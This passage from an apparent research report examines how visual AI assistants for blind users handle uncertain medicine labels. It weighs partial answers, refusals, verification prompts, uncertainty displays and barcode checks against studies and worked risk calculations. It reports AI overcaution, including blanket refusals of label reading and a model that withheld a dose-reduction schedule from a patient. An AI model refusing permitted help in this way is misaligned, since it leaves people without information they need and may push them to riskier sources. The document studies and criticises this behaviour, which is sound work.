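### Responses between answering and refusing

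The assistant can read out part of a label and decline to read the rest. The table lists four possible responses to a methotrexate label that is smudged after "take 4 tablets once a".

| Response | What the user might hear | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full refusal | "I can't read medicine labels" | Withholds everything, including the drug's name |
| Verbatim reading, without advice | "Take 4 tablets once a day" | Does nothing to prevent a misreading |
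| Withholding the uncertain field | "Take 4 tablets once a, and then a word I can't read" | Depends on the model knowing what it can't read |
| Asking for a better photograph | "The label is blurred, please take another picture" | The user may not know how to improve the picture |

Requiring verbatim reading is the least restrictive limit. *Guiding Multimodal Large Language Models with Blind and Low Vision People* (2025) includes an adapted version of Be My AI's instructions to its model, which require the model to transcribe text verbatim if the user asks. This should keep the assistant from adding interpretation, but a model that misreads "week" as "day" will still give "day" as the exact wording.

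Withholding only the uncertain field gives the user more useful information, but a partial answer can also mislead. Someone who hears "methotrexate, four tablets" may assume the dose is daily, as it is for most tablets. The assistant therefore has to say clearly that the frequency is missing and that the user needs to know it before taking any.

Models may need specific training to respond this way. Ren and colleagues also counted how often models described an image's harmless parts while warning about the rest. The best model did so for 12.9% of the harmful images, and most models either answered in full or refused. The task was different from reading a damaged label, but the result suggests that developers can't expect a careful partial answer by default.

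People seem to prefer partial answers to refusals. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people rate chatbot responses ranging from a flat refusal to a full answer. Partial answers reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals. However, these answers were deliberately vague and gave no sign that anything had been left out. That may be tactful when a chatbot is avoiding an offensive joke, but with a medicine label it would hide the fact that the dose is missing. A developer should design the assistant to give partial help and state clearly what it has left out.

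A short explanation can also make a refusal more acceptable, at least when refusals are rare. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people a series of 18 questions with prepared responses. When two responses were refusals, giving a reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5. When four were refusals, the increase, from 1.24 to 1.41, was not statistically significant. This is another reason to limit false alarms, because they can leave users less patient with a justified refusal.

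Asking for a better photograph could lead to a correct answer, and a useful request would tell the user how to take one, for example by saying "turn the bottle slightly to the left". The adapted Be My AI instructions allow the model to request a picture from another angle. One of the Be My AI users interviewed by Xie and colleagues was told that the picture was blurry and that the label should be in the frame. "I didn't know how to put the label on the frame," she said. Another described a human helper who told her to turn the lights on, whereas she expected an AI to say only "dark room". The assistant would also need another response ready if the second photograph was no better.

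### What people do after a refusal

Whether a refusal makes people safer depends on what they do instead, and there is little evidence about what they do. None of the studies described here followed someone from a refused medicine label to the dose they took. Adiniaev and colleagues state that they did not observe what users did next, so their study can't show whether the filter led people to ask a doctor, use a worse source or seek no other help.

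Studies of blind users offer some indirect evidence that people will turn to a human when an assistant refuses a task, as a developer would hope. Eight of the 14 people in Xie and colleagues' study turned to human helpers when they couldn't get the camera to capture what they wanted. A participant in the interviews by Sakib and colleagues said that if the AI was "acting weird" about a document or money, "I just hang up and call" a volunteer. But these users were reacting to a poor photograph or a strange answer, and people may react differently when an assistant seems able to read the label but declines to.

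Users who are refused may also switch to another app. Of the 20 participants in the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 17 already used more than one visual assistant, and 11 used Aira, which has human interpreters. Many could therefore reach a person or another AI in about a minute. The participants were all experienced users, mostly in the United States, so the study doesn't cover people with one app and nobody to call.

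One assistant may answer a health question that another refuses. When Adiniaev and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the same 500 health questions, it answered 218 of the 243 that Anthropic's filter had rerouted. It declined 95 questions in total, only 25 of which the filter had rerouted. If assistants differ this much on which medicine questions they refuse, a user refused by one will often get an answer from another that has no such limit, even if it reads labels less accurately.

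The experiment by Nahar and colleagues suggests that people would be tempted to switch to an assistant that answers instead of refusing. Participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than true ones. They also did not consider a system's answers more accurate because it sometimes refused. Participants rated answers to general questions and made no decisions about medicines, so someone holding a bottle of tablets may be more cautious. Still, the experiment gives little reason to think that users will see a refusal as a sign of quality and stay with the product.

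Advice to ask a professional helps only if one is available. In *IatroBench*, Gringras (2026) tested AI models on 60 medical scenarios designed so that caution could harm the patient. In one, a patient has ten days' supply of alprazolam, a sedative that is dangerous to stop suddenly. The patient's psychiatrist has retired, the next appointment is six weeks away and the family doctor won't prescribe the drug. Claude Opus declined in all five tests to give the patient a schedule for reducing the dose, though it warned against stopping suddenly and suggested ways to get a temporary prescription, including from a pharmacist or urgent care. When a psychiatrist described a similar case, the model gave a schedule every time.

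Gringras treats the missing schedule as a harm, and scores harm from omission separately from harm caused by wrong advice. Others could reasonably see the model's answer to the patient as good care, since ten days is too short for a safe reduction. This is hard to judge, and a second AI judge found no omission harm in 86.6% of the responses that the first evaluation had marked as harmful. The scenarios also concern medical advice, which is a bigger request than reading a printed label, and nobody observed real patients. Even so, scoring omissions separately means that a refusal isn't automatically counted as safe.

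### When refusal reduces harm

The condition for a refusal to do good is simple, although its inputs are mostly unknown. Suppose n people ask about medicine labels and the assistant would misread a share e₀ of them. If it answers, there are n × e₀ misreadings. If it refuses, a share d₁ of the users turn to an alternative with a misreading risk of e₁, a share d₂ turn to one with a risk of e₂, and so on. Refusing therefore changes the number of misreadings from n × e₀ to n × (d₁e₁ + d₂e₂ + …), and reduces it only if

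d₁e₁ + d₂e₂ + … < e₀

Refusing the task reduces harm only if the average risk of whatever users turn to instead is lower than the assistant's own. This comparison assumes that a misreading is equally likely to go unnoticed, and equally harmful, whatever its source. The expected-harm formula given earlier has separate terms for these two factors. Someone who skips a dose misreads nothing, so the risk entered for skipping is the harm of a missed dose divided by the harm of a misread one.

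The table uses invented numbers to compare two situations for a methotrexate user. The assistant's own risk of misreading is 5%. Most people can ask someone on a weekday afternoon, but few can late on a Sunday night.

| After the refusal, the user | Risk | Share, weekday | Risk × share | Share, Sunday night | Risk × share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks a person | 1% | 70% | 0.70% | 20% | 0.20% |
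| Tries another AI app | 6% | 15% | 0.90% | 45% | 2.70% |
| Guesses | 20% | 5% | 1.00% | 20% | 4.00% |
| Skips the dose | 5% | 10% | 0.50% | 15% | 0.75% |
| Total | | 100% | 3.10% | 100% | 7.65% |

For every 1,000 weekday requests, refusing cuts misreadings from 50 to the equivalent of 31. On Sunday night, it raises them to about 77. The drug, the assistant and the alternatives are the same in both cases, so whether refusing helps depends entirely on how many people can reach someone to ask. If the only choices were asking a person and guessing, at least 79% of users would have to ask for refusing to help.

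Whether refusing helps also depends on the drug. The table gives skipping a risk of only 5% because missing one weekly dose of methotrexate is usually minor. If missing a dose of another medicine did half as much harm as misreading its label, the weekday total would rise from 3.1% to 7.6%, and refusing would do more harm than good even on weekdays.

A useful refusal can also become harmful when the model improves. If an update cuts the assistant's risk from 5% to 2%, the weekday alternatives, at 3.1%, become riskier than the assistant. A developer who adds a refusal should therefore review it whenever the model changes, as well as when someone complains.

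Refusing selectively is much easier to justify. Suppose the assistant can identify the tenth of labels it is least sure about, and these contain 60% of its misreadings. Out of 1,000 labels, it would misread 30 of the 100 uncertain ones (30%) and 20 of the other 900 (about 2.2%). Refusing to read the uncertain labels reduces harm on both the weekday and Sunday night, while refusing to read the others increases it on both. Smudged labels would be harder for other apps too, but even if the alternative app misread 30% of them, the total risk after a refusal on Sunday would be only about 18%, compared with 30% if the assistant answered.

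This is the best argument for withholding a doubtful field instead of refusing every medicine label. It depends on the assistant being less confident when it is wrong, which is far from certain because models have given some of their most confident answers to the hardest questions. If confidence were unrelated to errors, the uncertain tenth of answers would have the same 5% risk as the rest, and withholding them would be no better than refusing at random.

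### The right to read one's own medicine bottle

Another objection to refusing to read a medicine bottle to a blind person because the assistant might make a mistake is that it holds that person to a standard nobody else has to meet. This objection applies whichever choice causes fewer injuries. Sighted adults are allowed to read their own medicine bottles when they are tired, hurried or without their glasses. When Davis and colleagues found that patients often misunderstood labels, people proposed better labels.

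A refusal can also reduce users' privacy, since they may have to tell a relative or a stranger about an antidepressant or an HIV drug to get the label read. The people Dey and colleagues interviewed valued AI partly because it spared them such disclosures. A blanket refusal also prevents careful users, as well as careless ones, from deciding for themselves when to ask a human.

Defenders of the refusal can reply that a sighted person who is unsure can look again, whereas a blind user may be told the wrong dose with no sign of the error. The developer can measure how often the assistant misreads labels, but the user generally can't, and it is hard to accept a risk freely without knowing how large it is. One faulty model may also repeat the same mistake for thousands of people. The person who takes the medicine isn't always the person who asked, since blind parents and carers measure out doses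 for others.

These points are sound, but they support informing users honestly more than they support a blanket refusal. A developer could publish error rates for medicine labels and tell users when a field is doubtful. Dey and colleagues suggest a more cautious mode for medical, financial and navigation tasks, which the user could switch on or the context could trigger. Letting the user choose the mode respects their independence more, but protects only people who realise they need it. The case for overriding that choice is strongest when the medicine is for a child.

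OpenAI faced a similar dispute in 2023 over whether GPT-4V should describe faces. Blind people testing Be My AI wanted to know what friends, strangers and they themselves looked like. OpenAI acknowledged that sighted people get this information by standing in a public place or looking in a mirror. Be My Eyes received many impassioned comments, including one from a tester who had valued hearing descriptions of relatives who had died. OpenAI cited privacy, privacy laws and the danger of biased descriptions as reasons against describing faces.

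OpenAI's compromise was to develop safeguards that would let Be My Eyes describe people's features without naming anyone. OpenAI reported that the model refused more than 98% of requests to identify people, so it could enforce that limit fairly well. But the system card left open whether visually impaired people should receive special consideration in such rules.

The argument for access is in one respect stronger for medicine labels than for faces, because a label usually contains the user's own information, while describing a face can intrude on the person in the picture. The main risk with a label is that the assistant gets it wrong. OpenAI's compromise on faces is still a useful model because it separated the part of the task that caused most concern from the rest, instead of refusing all of it.

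Exempting blind users from a task limit would require them to disclose their disability, which sighted users never have to do. *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (2025) describes a blind participant who had found that a photo assistant would describe people only after he made this disclosure. For medicine labels, the exemption would also be a poor safety measure, because it would lift the limit for the people least able to notice a misreading. A rule based on how clearly the assistant can read the label would avoid both problems, since it would treat a blind user the same as a sighted traveller with a foreign blister pack.

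## Asking the user to check the answer

A verification prompt gives the user an answer and asks them to check it, whereas a refusal gives no answer and a disclaimer asks for no action. For example, the assistant might read out a methotrexate label and add, "Before you take any, ring the pharmacy and ask how often to take it." The prompt prevents an injury only if the user does the check and the check can reveal the error.

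### Four things a prompt can ask for

A prompt can ask the user to confirm that the answer fits what they know, compare it with something else, retake the photograph, or consult a person.

| Request | What the methotrexate user might hear | What it can reveal | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm | "Is once a day how you normally take it?" | A clash with what the user already knows | The medicine is new to the user |
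| Compare | "Does this feel like your usual bottle?" | The wrong bottle | The bottle is right but the assistant misread a word |
| Retake | "Turn the bottle a little to the left and take another picture" | Glare, or a line that runs out of view | The model misreads sharp print |
| Consult | "Ask the pharmacist how often you take it" | Nearly any misreading | Nobody is available |

Each request has to suit someone who can't see the label. *VIABench* (2026), a test of AI models on videos from blind people, includes a user who wants to know how long a washing machine has left to run. Some open models replied that the time was "visible on top of the machine". The prompt "please check the label" has the same problem because it relies on the user's sight.

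### How blind people already check

For *Misfitting With AI* (2024), Alharbi, Lor and colleagues interviewed 26 blind people who used visual assistants at least weekly. Most recommended learning an app's weaknesses by trying it on familiar things. One participant photographed a bar they knew well and caught Be My AI listing brands that the bar didn't sell. Others shook cans to tell beans from corn, or felt a shirt's fabric to correct its reported colour. For important matters, some planned to ask a sighted friend or relative.

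After Be My AI read out the extension number of an office phone, one participant dialled it to see whether that phone would ring. The call went to the school counselor instead. Dialling the number exposed the mistake at almost no risk, but a user could only test a medicine dose in the same way by taking it.

Medicine boxes in the EU carry the product's name in braille, so a braille reader can check the name without the assistant. But they can't tell by touch whether a bottle's label says "once a week" or "once a day".

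Participants also corrected some errors from experience. They knew that text recognition often turns "dot com" into "dot corn", and one heard "Heetos" and understood Cheetos. Other errors were not recognizable from the output. One participant heard from Seeing AI that some paperwork was due by October 1st, but the "10/01" on the page meant January 10th. The same mistake with an expiry date could make a medicine seem usable for almost nine months too long.

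The study probably underrepresents medicines, because the researchers asked participants not to photograph medical information just to provide examples.

Some people challenge the assistant directly. One participant asked Be My AI whether the "hiking pole" in a photograph was really a white cane, and the assistant kept calling it a hiking pole. Someone interviewed by Sakib and colleagues asked an AI whether a shirt was really red, and the AI apologised and changed its answer to maroon. Neither user got any new evidence about the object. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes people who suspected that a chatbot was wrong but raised their doubts with the same chatbot. One gave it reasons for disagreeing and reported that "it convinced me".

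Checking takes effort, and people limit how much of it they do. In the interviews for *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), one participant opened several chatbots at once to compare their answers, while 22 had stopped using AI for particular tasks but kept using it for others. Whether stopping is safer depends on what they use instead, as it does when an assistant refuses a task.

Making people trust an assistant less may not lead them to check its answers more. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), a survey of 153 frequent chatbot users, found no detectable link between trust and checking (r = 0.01, 95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.17). The survey compared different people, so it doesn't show whether one person checks less as their own trust grows. But it makes a strong link unlikely, at least for everyday chatbot use, and suggests that developers may achieve more by making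 checks easier than by making people suspicious.

### An experiment on catching errors

*Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (Hong and Kacorri, 2024) measured how many errors blind people notice when asked to look for them. The researchers sent 15 grocery products and a phone running a recognition app to the homes of 12 blind and low-vision people. They had trained the app on photographs of the same products taken by other blind people, and it said "Don't know" when its confidence was low.

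Participants first heard the list of products. They then picked one at random, photographed it, heard the app's answer, and said whether they thought the answer was right and how sure they were. After going through all 15 products, they went through them again in a different order. The app was right in 76% of trials.

On average, participants caught 49% of the errors. They rejected fewer than 4% of the correct answers. Eight of the 12 disagreed that errors were hard to identify.

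Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether an answer was wrong. They were certain or very certain in 90% of the trials where they accepted a correct answer and 84% of those where they accepted a wrong one. These figures imply that about 14.4% of all accepted answers were wrong, compared with 13.6% of those accepted with confidence. A prompt to "check again if you aren't sure" would therefore miss most of the wrong answers that users accept.

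Participants didn't get better at catching errors with practice either. They caught 51% in the first round and 46% in the second, a difference that was not statistically significant, while their average decision time fell from 6.75 to 4.22 seconds. They were less certain the second time, partly because the app had given different answers for the same object. One participant noticed an error only by comparing two similar cans that the app had labeled apricot.

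The experiment was small, and the app gave only short object labels, such as "diet coke", instead of the sentences a vision-language model writes. Nothing was at stake, so people might take more care with a medicine. But the conditions were otherwise unusually good for catching errors. Participants knew that the app made mistakes, they had to judge every answer, and they could feel the weight and shape of the product. A new methotrexate patient who hears "once a day" has no such clues. Outside the experiment, participants checked far less. They described 20 cases of a person regularly using a particular app, and in nine of them the person never verified the output.

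### Making people think before they accept

Some designs make it harder to accept an answer without thinking. Researchers call these cognitive forcing functions. The term comes from medicine, where a doctor might have to name a second possible diagnosis before settling on the first. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in an experiment with results from 199 people.

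Participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested which ingredient to replace and was right 75% of the time. Its errors were fairly similar to misreadings, because each time it had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates in the picture.

The researchers tested three forcing designs. In one, participants had to click to see the AI's suggestion. In another, they answered first and could then revise. In the third, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion. Other participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and some had no AI. The table shows how well people identified the main source of carbohydrates when the AI was wrong.

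| Condition | Followed the wrong suggestion | Found the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 64% | 8% |
| Forcing designs | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | No suggestion to follow | 49% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right answers, but people who never saw the AI's suggestion still did much better. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from each other. Across all questions, including those the AI got right, people performed about as well with forcing as without it.

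When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. This is a problem for consumer products. A researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* said that consumers typically abandon systems that demand mental effort, though professionals may tolerate the effort when the stakes are high. Designs that force users to think might also help least the users who need them most, because the benefits went mostly to people who enjoy hard thinking.

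A more basic problem is that forcing works by making people use their own evidence. Everyone in the experiment could see the meal. An assistant could copy the second design by asking "How often do you expect to take this?" before it reads the label. A patient who had taken the medicine for a long time would answer "once a week" and notice if the assistant's reading was different, but a new patient would have to guess, and might well say "once a day".

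Later experiments with language models give mixed results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan and draft for writing tasks, some of which contained planted errors. One group had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, another considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth had no such questions. People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer flawed drafts than those who considered changes, but neither group differed significantly from the group with no questions. Participants found considering changes more helpful than looking for assumptions. A further analysis, adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, linked looking for assumptions to less accurate feedback than having no questions, so the benefit is doubtful.

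Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, tested six kinds of friction on 24 people doing short writing tasks. One design required prompts of at least 20 words, another hid the reply after 15 seconds, and a third showed it only while the user held down four keys. All six increased workload and time. The extra effort was useful when people put it into the content of the reply, but a nuisance when it went into satisfying the rule. For a blind person with a bottle in one hand, holding down four keys would mostly be a nuisance, and a 15-second window might close before the phone had finished reading the reply aloud.

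A delay may be more useful if it gives the user something to inspect. *VArify* (2026), a system for questions about food science, showed users the retrieved evidence before the answer. One participant examined the evidence first, as intended, but another found the sequence confusing, and two sometimes overlooked the control that revealed the answer. The paper also warns that an AI-written summary of the evidence can omit or distort parts of it. An assistant that recited a label's exact words as evidence for its answer would have this problem, because both would come from the same reading of the label.

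### Telling the user how sure the assistant is

The assistant could instead state its uncertainty and let the user decide whether to check. Earlier experiments found that phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" made people less likely to agree with an AI search engine. More detailed displays of uncertainty can increase agreement.

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with prepared AI answers, half of which were wrong. The answers showed uncertainty for the whole response, each step of the reasoning, each word, or not at all. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding whether to accept an answer.

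| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the AI | Clicked a link | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 55.7% | 65.7% |
| The whole response | 65.7% | No significant change | 61.7% |
| Each step | 66.9% | 31.8% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 73.0% | No significant change | 64.8% |

None of the uncertainty displays made people significantly more accurate. Showing uncertainty for each step reduced web searches from 34.2% to 24.7%, apparently because people treated the display as a substitute for checking. Showing it for each word made them more likely to agree with the AI. All the participants had degrees and read the displays as bars, diagrams or coloured text, so the exact effects may not carry over to speech. But a developer shouldn't assume that hearing "I am 80% sure" will prompt users to check with a pharmacist.

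*Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) tested people in a position closer to that of a blind user. Participants judged whether a vision-language model had correctly answered a question about a photograph they could not see. Some saw only the model's answer and explanation, while others also saw a quality score.

The score combines two measures. For the first, a model turns the explanation into yes-or-no questions about the image, and a second model, or the same one, answers them:

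fidelity = number of "yes" answers / number of questions

The second measure tests whether the explanation rules out other answers. It hides the answers mentioned in the explanation, then compares how strongly the remaining text supports each candidate:

contrast = support for the chosen answer / total support for all candidates

Suppose the assistant explains why it read "once a day", and the checking model confirms three of the four details, so fidelity is 0.75. If the explanation supports "day" with strength 0.5 and "week" with strength 0.4, contrast is about 0.56. Their product, 0.42, is low enough to justify a warning.

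On one set of ordinary photographs, showing participants this product raised their accuracy by 11.1 percentage points and reduced the rate at which they believed wrong answers by 15.4 points. The benefit depended on how well the number matched the model's real accuracy, and it made little difference whether the researchers described the number as fidelity, contrast or plain confidence.

That match was poor for GPT-4o's answers about photographs taken by blind people, the kind of photographs a visual assistant would need to handle. The combined score was slightly higher on average for wrong answers than for right ones, though the difference was not statistically significant. He, Srinivasan and colleagues attribute this mostly to the dataset, which marks some valid answers as wrong. GPT-4o was also checking its own explanations, so it could have confirmed its own mistakes. The researchers did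 not test the scores with blind users.

Blind people disagree about whether they want an app to rate its own accuracy. One person interviewed by Alharbi and colleagues would use a rating of 80% as a signal to find someone to read the document. Another doubted that an app could calculate its accuracy without the original to compare against, and a third had no time for the extra information. One participant wanted the app to say where in the document the uncertainty was. On a medicine label, that would be much more useful than an overall score, because an answer can be 95% right and still give the wrong dosing frequency.

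### What hospitals learned from alerts and double checks

For decades, hospitals have asked staff to check medicines. Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, interactions and unusual doses, and doctors can usually dismiss the warnings. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues reviewed the research in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006) and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of alerts.

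Overriding an alert can be the right decision. In *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014) found that clinicians overrode about half of 157,483 alerts. The researchers judged 53% of the overrides they reviewed to be appropriate. But when many alerts aren't worth acting on, people may stop reading the ones that are. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) found that each additional reminder during a patient's visit made the clinician 30% less likely to accept one.

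An assistant could train its users to ignore prompts in the same way. Suppose someone has the assistant read five medicine labels a week, and it misreads 2% of them. If it asked the user to check every answer, it would interrupt them 260 times a year for about five errors.

Nurses also use double checks, in which a second nurse confirms the drug and dose before the patient receives it. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), Westbrook, Li and colleagues watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of those doses. Required checks had no significant association with errors (odds ratio 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21).

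The second nurse rarely made a fresh judgement, so this result doesn't show that a second check is useless. In 92.5% of the cases where a double-check was required, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, which the researchers called priming. Only 36 checks, or 1%, were independent. When nurses chose to double-check a dose that didn't require it, errors were less likely (odds ratio 0.71). These nurses may have chosen the doses that worried them, or they may have been more careful in general. The study was observational, so its data can't distinguish between these explanations.

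The person at home has fewer defences than a hospital patient. A doctor who dismisses an alert knows something about the drug, and a pharmacist or nurse may still catch the error. The person alone with the methotrexate bottle may have neither of these protections. But a patient takes far fewer medicines than a doctor prescribes, and has a stronger personal interest in getting them right.

The finding about priming also applies here. A sighted neighbour who is asked "The label says once a day, is that right?" may just glance at the bottle and agree, but one who is asked "What does it say about how often to take these?" has to read it. When the assistant tells the user to check with someone else, it should therefore suggest the open-ended question.

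### What a second AI reading is worth

Many blind users check one app against another. The assistant could prompt users to do this or do it automatically. A second reading is less useful the more often both readings are wrong on the same text.

Let p be the chance that each reading is wrong and r the correlation between their errors. If the errors were independent, both readings would be wrong with probability p². Correlation adds a term:

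P(both wrong) = p² + r × p(1 − p)

The added term is the covariance, which measures how much more often the errors coincide than they would by chance. The table uses an error rate of 5%.

| Correlation r | Both readings wrong | Chance that the second is wrong when the first is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.73% | 14.5% |
| 0.3 | 1.68% | 33.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.63% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 100% |

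With independent errors, a second reading reduces the risk twentyfold. With a correlation of 0.5, it roughly halves it.

Two wrong readings don't always match. If one app gives "once a day" and the other "once a month", the user learns that something is wrong, although both apps have failed. The user misses the error only when both apps give the same wrong value, so the risk of an undetected error is lower than it appears from the table. For a dose it may not be much lower, because models that can't read a word tend to give the most common one instead, and two models may well give the same word.

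Suppose the correlation between the two apps' errors is 0.5, and when both misread a label, they give the same wrong value 80% of the time. Out of 1,000 labels, the first app misreads 50. The second gives the same wrong value on 21 of these and disagrees on the other 29, which exposes those errors. It also disagrees on about 24 labels that the first app read correctly. When the apps agree, the chance that they are wrong is about 2.2%, compared with 5% for one app alone.

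A shared photograph is enough to make errors correlated. Imagine that 10% of labels are smudged and each app misreads 41% of them, while the other 90% are clear and each app misreads 1%. The overall error rate is 5%. Even if the apps err independently on any given label, both are wrong with probability

0.10 × 0.41² + 0.90 × 0.01² = 1.69%

This is almost seven times the 0.25% expected if the apps failed independently, and corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3. The apps fail together because the same smudge obscures the text for each of them.

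Two apps may also share a model. When Alharbi and colleagues conducted their interviews, Be My AI ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, so checking it against ChatGPT would have been close to asking the same model twice. Users usually can't tell which model an app runs on. In the pill study by Sheikh and colleagues, every version of GPT-4 misread the same three pills, so a second reading of those pills would only have given false reassurance.

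A developer can make the two readers less likely to share an error by giving the second a new photograph from another angle, which may remove the glare. The second reader should also be a model from another company or a conventional text recogniser, which is less likely to complete a familiar sentence. It should not be given the first answer, because it may repeat it, as a nurse who had been told what to expect would.

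When two answers disagree, the user may not be able to tell which is right. One person interviewed by Alharbi and colleagues photographed a room with two apps, heard "clock" from one and "hat" from the other, and had no way to decide between them. Conflicting readings of a medicine label are a good reason to withhold the doubtful field or send the user to a pharmacist, rather than try a third app to see which reading it matches.

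### When a prompt is worth the interruption

The number of errors that prompts catch is roughly

caught = n × q × c × k

where n is the number of prompts, q is the share that concern a wrong answer, c is the chance that the user does the check, and k is the chance that the check reveals the error. The table compares two policies for 1,000 medicine labels, of which the assistant misreads 20. All the inputs are invented, and the second policy assumes, like the earlier example of selective refusal, that the least certain tenth of labels contains 60% of the misreadings.

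| Prompt | n | q | c | k | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AI can make mistakes, please verify", on every answer | 1,000 | 2% | 20% | 50% | 2 |
| A named check of one doubtful field, on the least certain tenth | 100 | 12% | 60% | 90% | 6.5 |

The targeted prompt catches about three times as many errors with a tenth of the interruptions. Keeping prompts rare raises q, and should also raise c because people have less reason to ignore them. Naming a single field makes the check shorter, so more people will do it. Suggesting a check that the user can perform raises k, which is close to zero if a blind person who lives alone hears only "please check the label".

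For the smudged methotrexate label, the assistant could say, "I can't read how often to take these. Before you take any, ring the pharmacy and ask." It could also offer to dial the number on the label. If it misreads that number, the user will notice the mistake as soon as the wrong person answers.

The prompt also has to cover what to do if nobody answers the phone. A delay matters far more with insulin than with weekly methotrexate, so a general assistant that can't tell the two apart should direct the user to an out-of-hours service rather than advise waiting.

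Even with the better prompt in the table, 13 or 14 of the 20 misreadings go uncaught. Eight of them never trigger a prompt because the assistant was confident in its misreading.

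## Checks that do not depend on the user's vigilance

A developer could have the system compare every answer about medicine with another source before the phone speaks it, and withhold the answer if the two disagree. This could catch misreadings that never trigger a prompt, even when the user doesn't suspect an error.

In the earlier formula for prompts, c was the chance that the user did the check. If the system does it on every label, c is 1. If 20 of 1,000 labels are again misread and the check can reveal 60% of those errors, it exposes 12, nearly twice as many as the targeted prompt caught. Blocking the answer when the check fails stops all 12, whereas reading it out with a warning lets six through if half the users ignore the warning.

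Blocking also stops some correct answers. If the check wrongly rejects 5% of the 980 correct readings, 49 people have to find another way to learn what their label says. (All these rates are invented.) A developer therefore has to plan what happens after a failed check as carefully as the check itself.

### Scanning the barcode

The barcode on a manufacturer's pack contains a number that identifies one product. In the US this number is usually based on the National Drug Code, which specifies the company, drug, strength, form and pack size. The assistant reads the barcode in the photograph, looks up its number in a drug database and compares the entry with the model's reading of the label. If the model read "haloperidol 5 mg" and the number belongs to the 0.5 mg tablet, the assistant blocks the model's answer and gives the database entry instead.

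Barcodes also contain a safeguard that printed doses lack. In the 12-digit format common on US packs, the last digit is chosen so that

3 × (d₁ + d₃ + … + d₁₁) + (d₂ + d₄ + … + d₁₂) is a multiple of 10

The digits in a product barcode must satisfy an arithmetic rule. Misreading any single digit breaks the rule, so a damaged barcode usually produces no answer instead of the wrong product. A printed dose has no such rule, so if a smudge turns "2.5 mg" into "25 mg", arithmetic can't reveal the mistake.

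A product code can't confirm a patient's dose, because it is the same for every patient. One person may take four methotrexate tablets a week and another six, from boxes with identical barcodes. US pharmacists also tend to count tablets from a large stock bottle into a plain one, which lacks the manufacturer's barcode. Any barcode on the new label is usually the pharmacy's own reference number, which an outside app can't interpret. Barcodes suit allergen lists better, provided the database keeps up with recipe changes, since everyone who buys the same biscuits gets the same ingredients.

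The best evidence on scanning medicines comes from hospitals. A nurse scans the patient's wristband and the medicine, and the system compares both with the doctor's electronic order. Poon and colleagues observed 14,041 doses at one US hospital as it introduced such a system (*Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration*, 2010).

| Error rate | Units without scanning | Units with scanning |
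|---|---|---|
| Errors in giving medicines, except wrong timing | 11.5% | 6.8% |
| Potentially harmful errors, except wrong timing | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| Errors in copying out orders | 6.1% | 0% |

This is a large improvement, but the study was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the hospital may have contributed. A barcode would help an assistant at home less, because the assistant has no doctor's order to compare with the scan. The copying errors presumably vanished because the orders passed between computers and nobody had to copy them. This is encouraging for designs in which the pharmacy sends the label's text directly to the patient's phone.

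### How nurses get round the scanner

Hospital barcode scanners can be less strict than they seem, because nurses can usually override them. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) identified 15 kinds of workaround and 31 causes, using observation, interviews, meetings and computer logs from five US hospitals. Some nurses kept copies of patients' wristband barcodes on their belt rings or on doorjambs. Others scanned one packet several times instead of each packet in the dose, so the scanner would not have detected a different medicine among them.

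In one month's logs from four of the hospitals, nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of 307,698 doses. The most common recorded reason was a failed scan, which accounted for 24,620 doses. Another 5,062 overrides involved missing or unreadable barcodes, including on medicines that patients had brought from home, and some barcodes were covered by stickers reminding staff to scan them.

Staff kept using workarounds as bar-code scanning became common. The share of US hospitals using bedside scanning rose from 1.5% in 2002 to 92.6% in 2016, according to *The Impact of Technology on Safe Medicines Use and Pharmacy Practice*. In the Netherlands, van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues (2018) watched staff give 5,793 doses and saw workarounds in 66% of cases (*Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration*). The odds of an error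 were about three times as high when there was a workaround (odds ratio 3.06, 95% confidence interval 2.49 to 3.78). Busy shifts may cause both workarounds and errors, so workarounds may not explain all of the difference. Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021) describes a later Norwegian study in which nurses departed from the scanning rules in more than half of observations.

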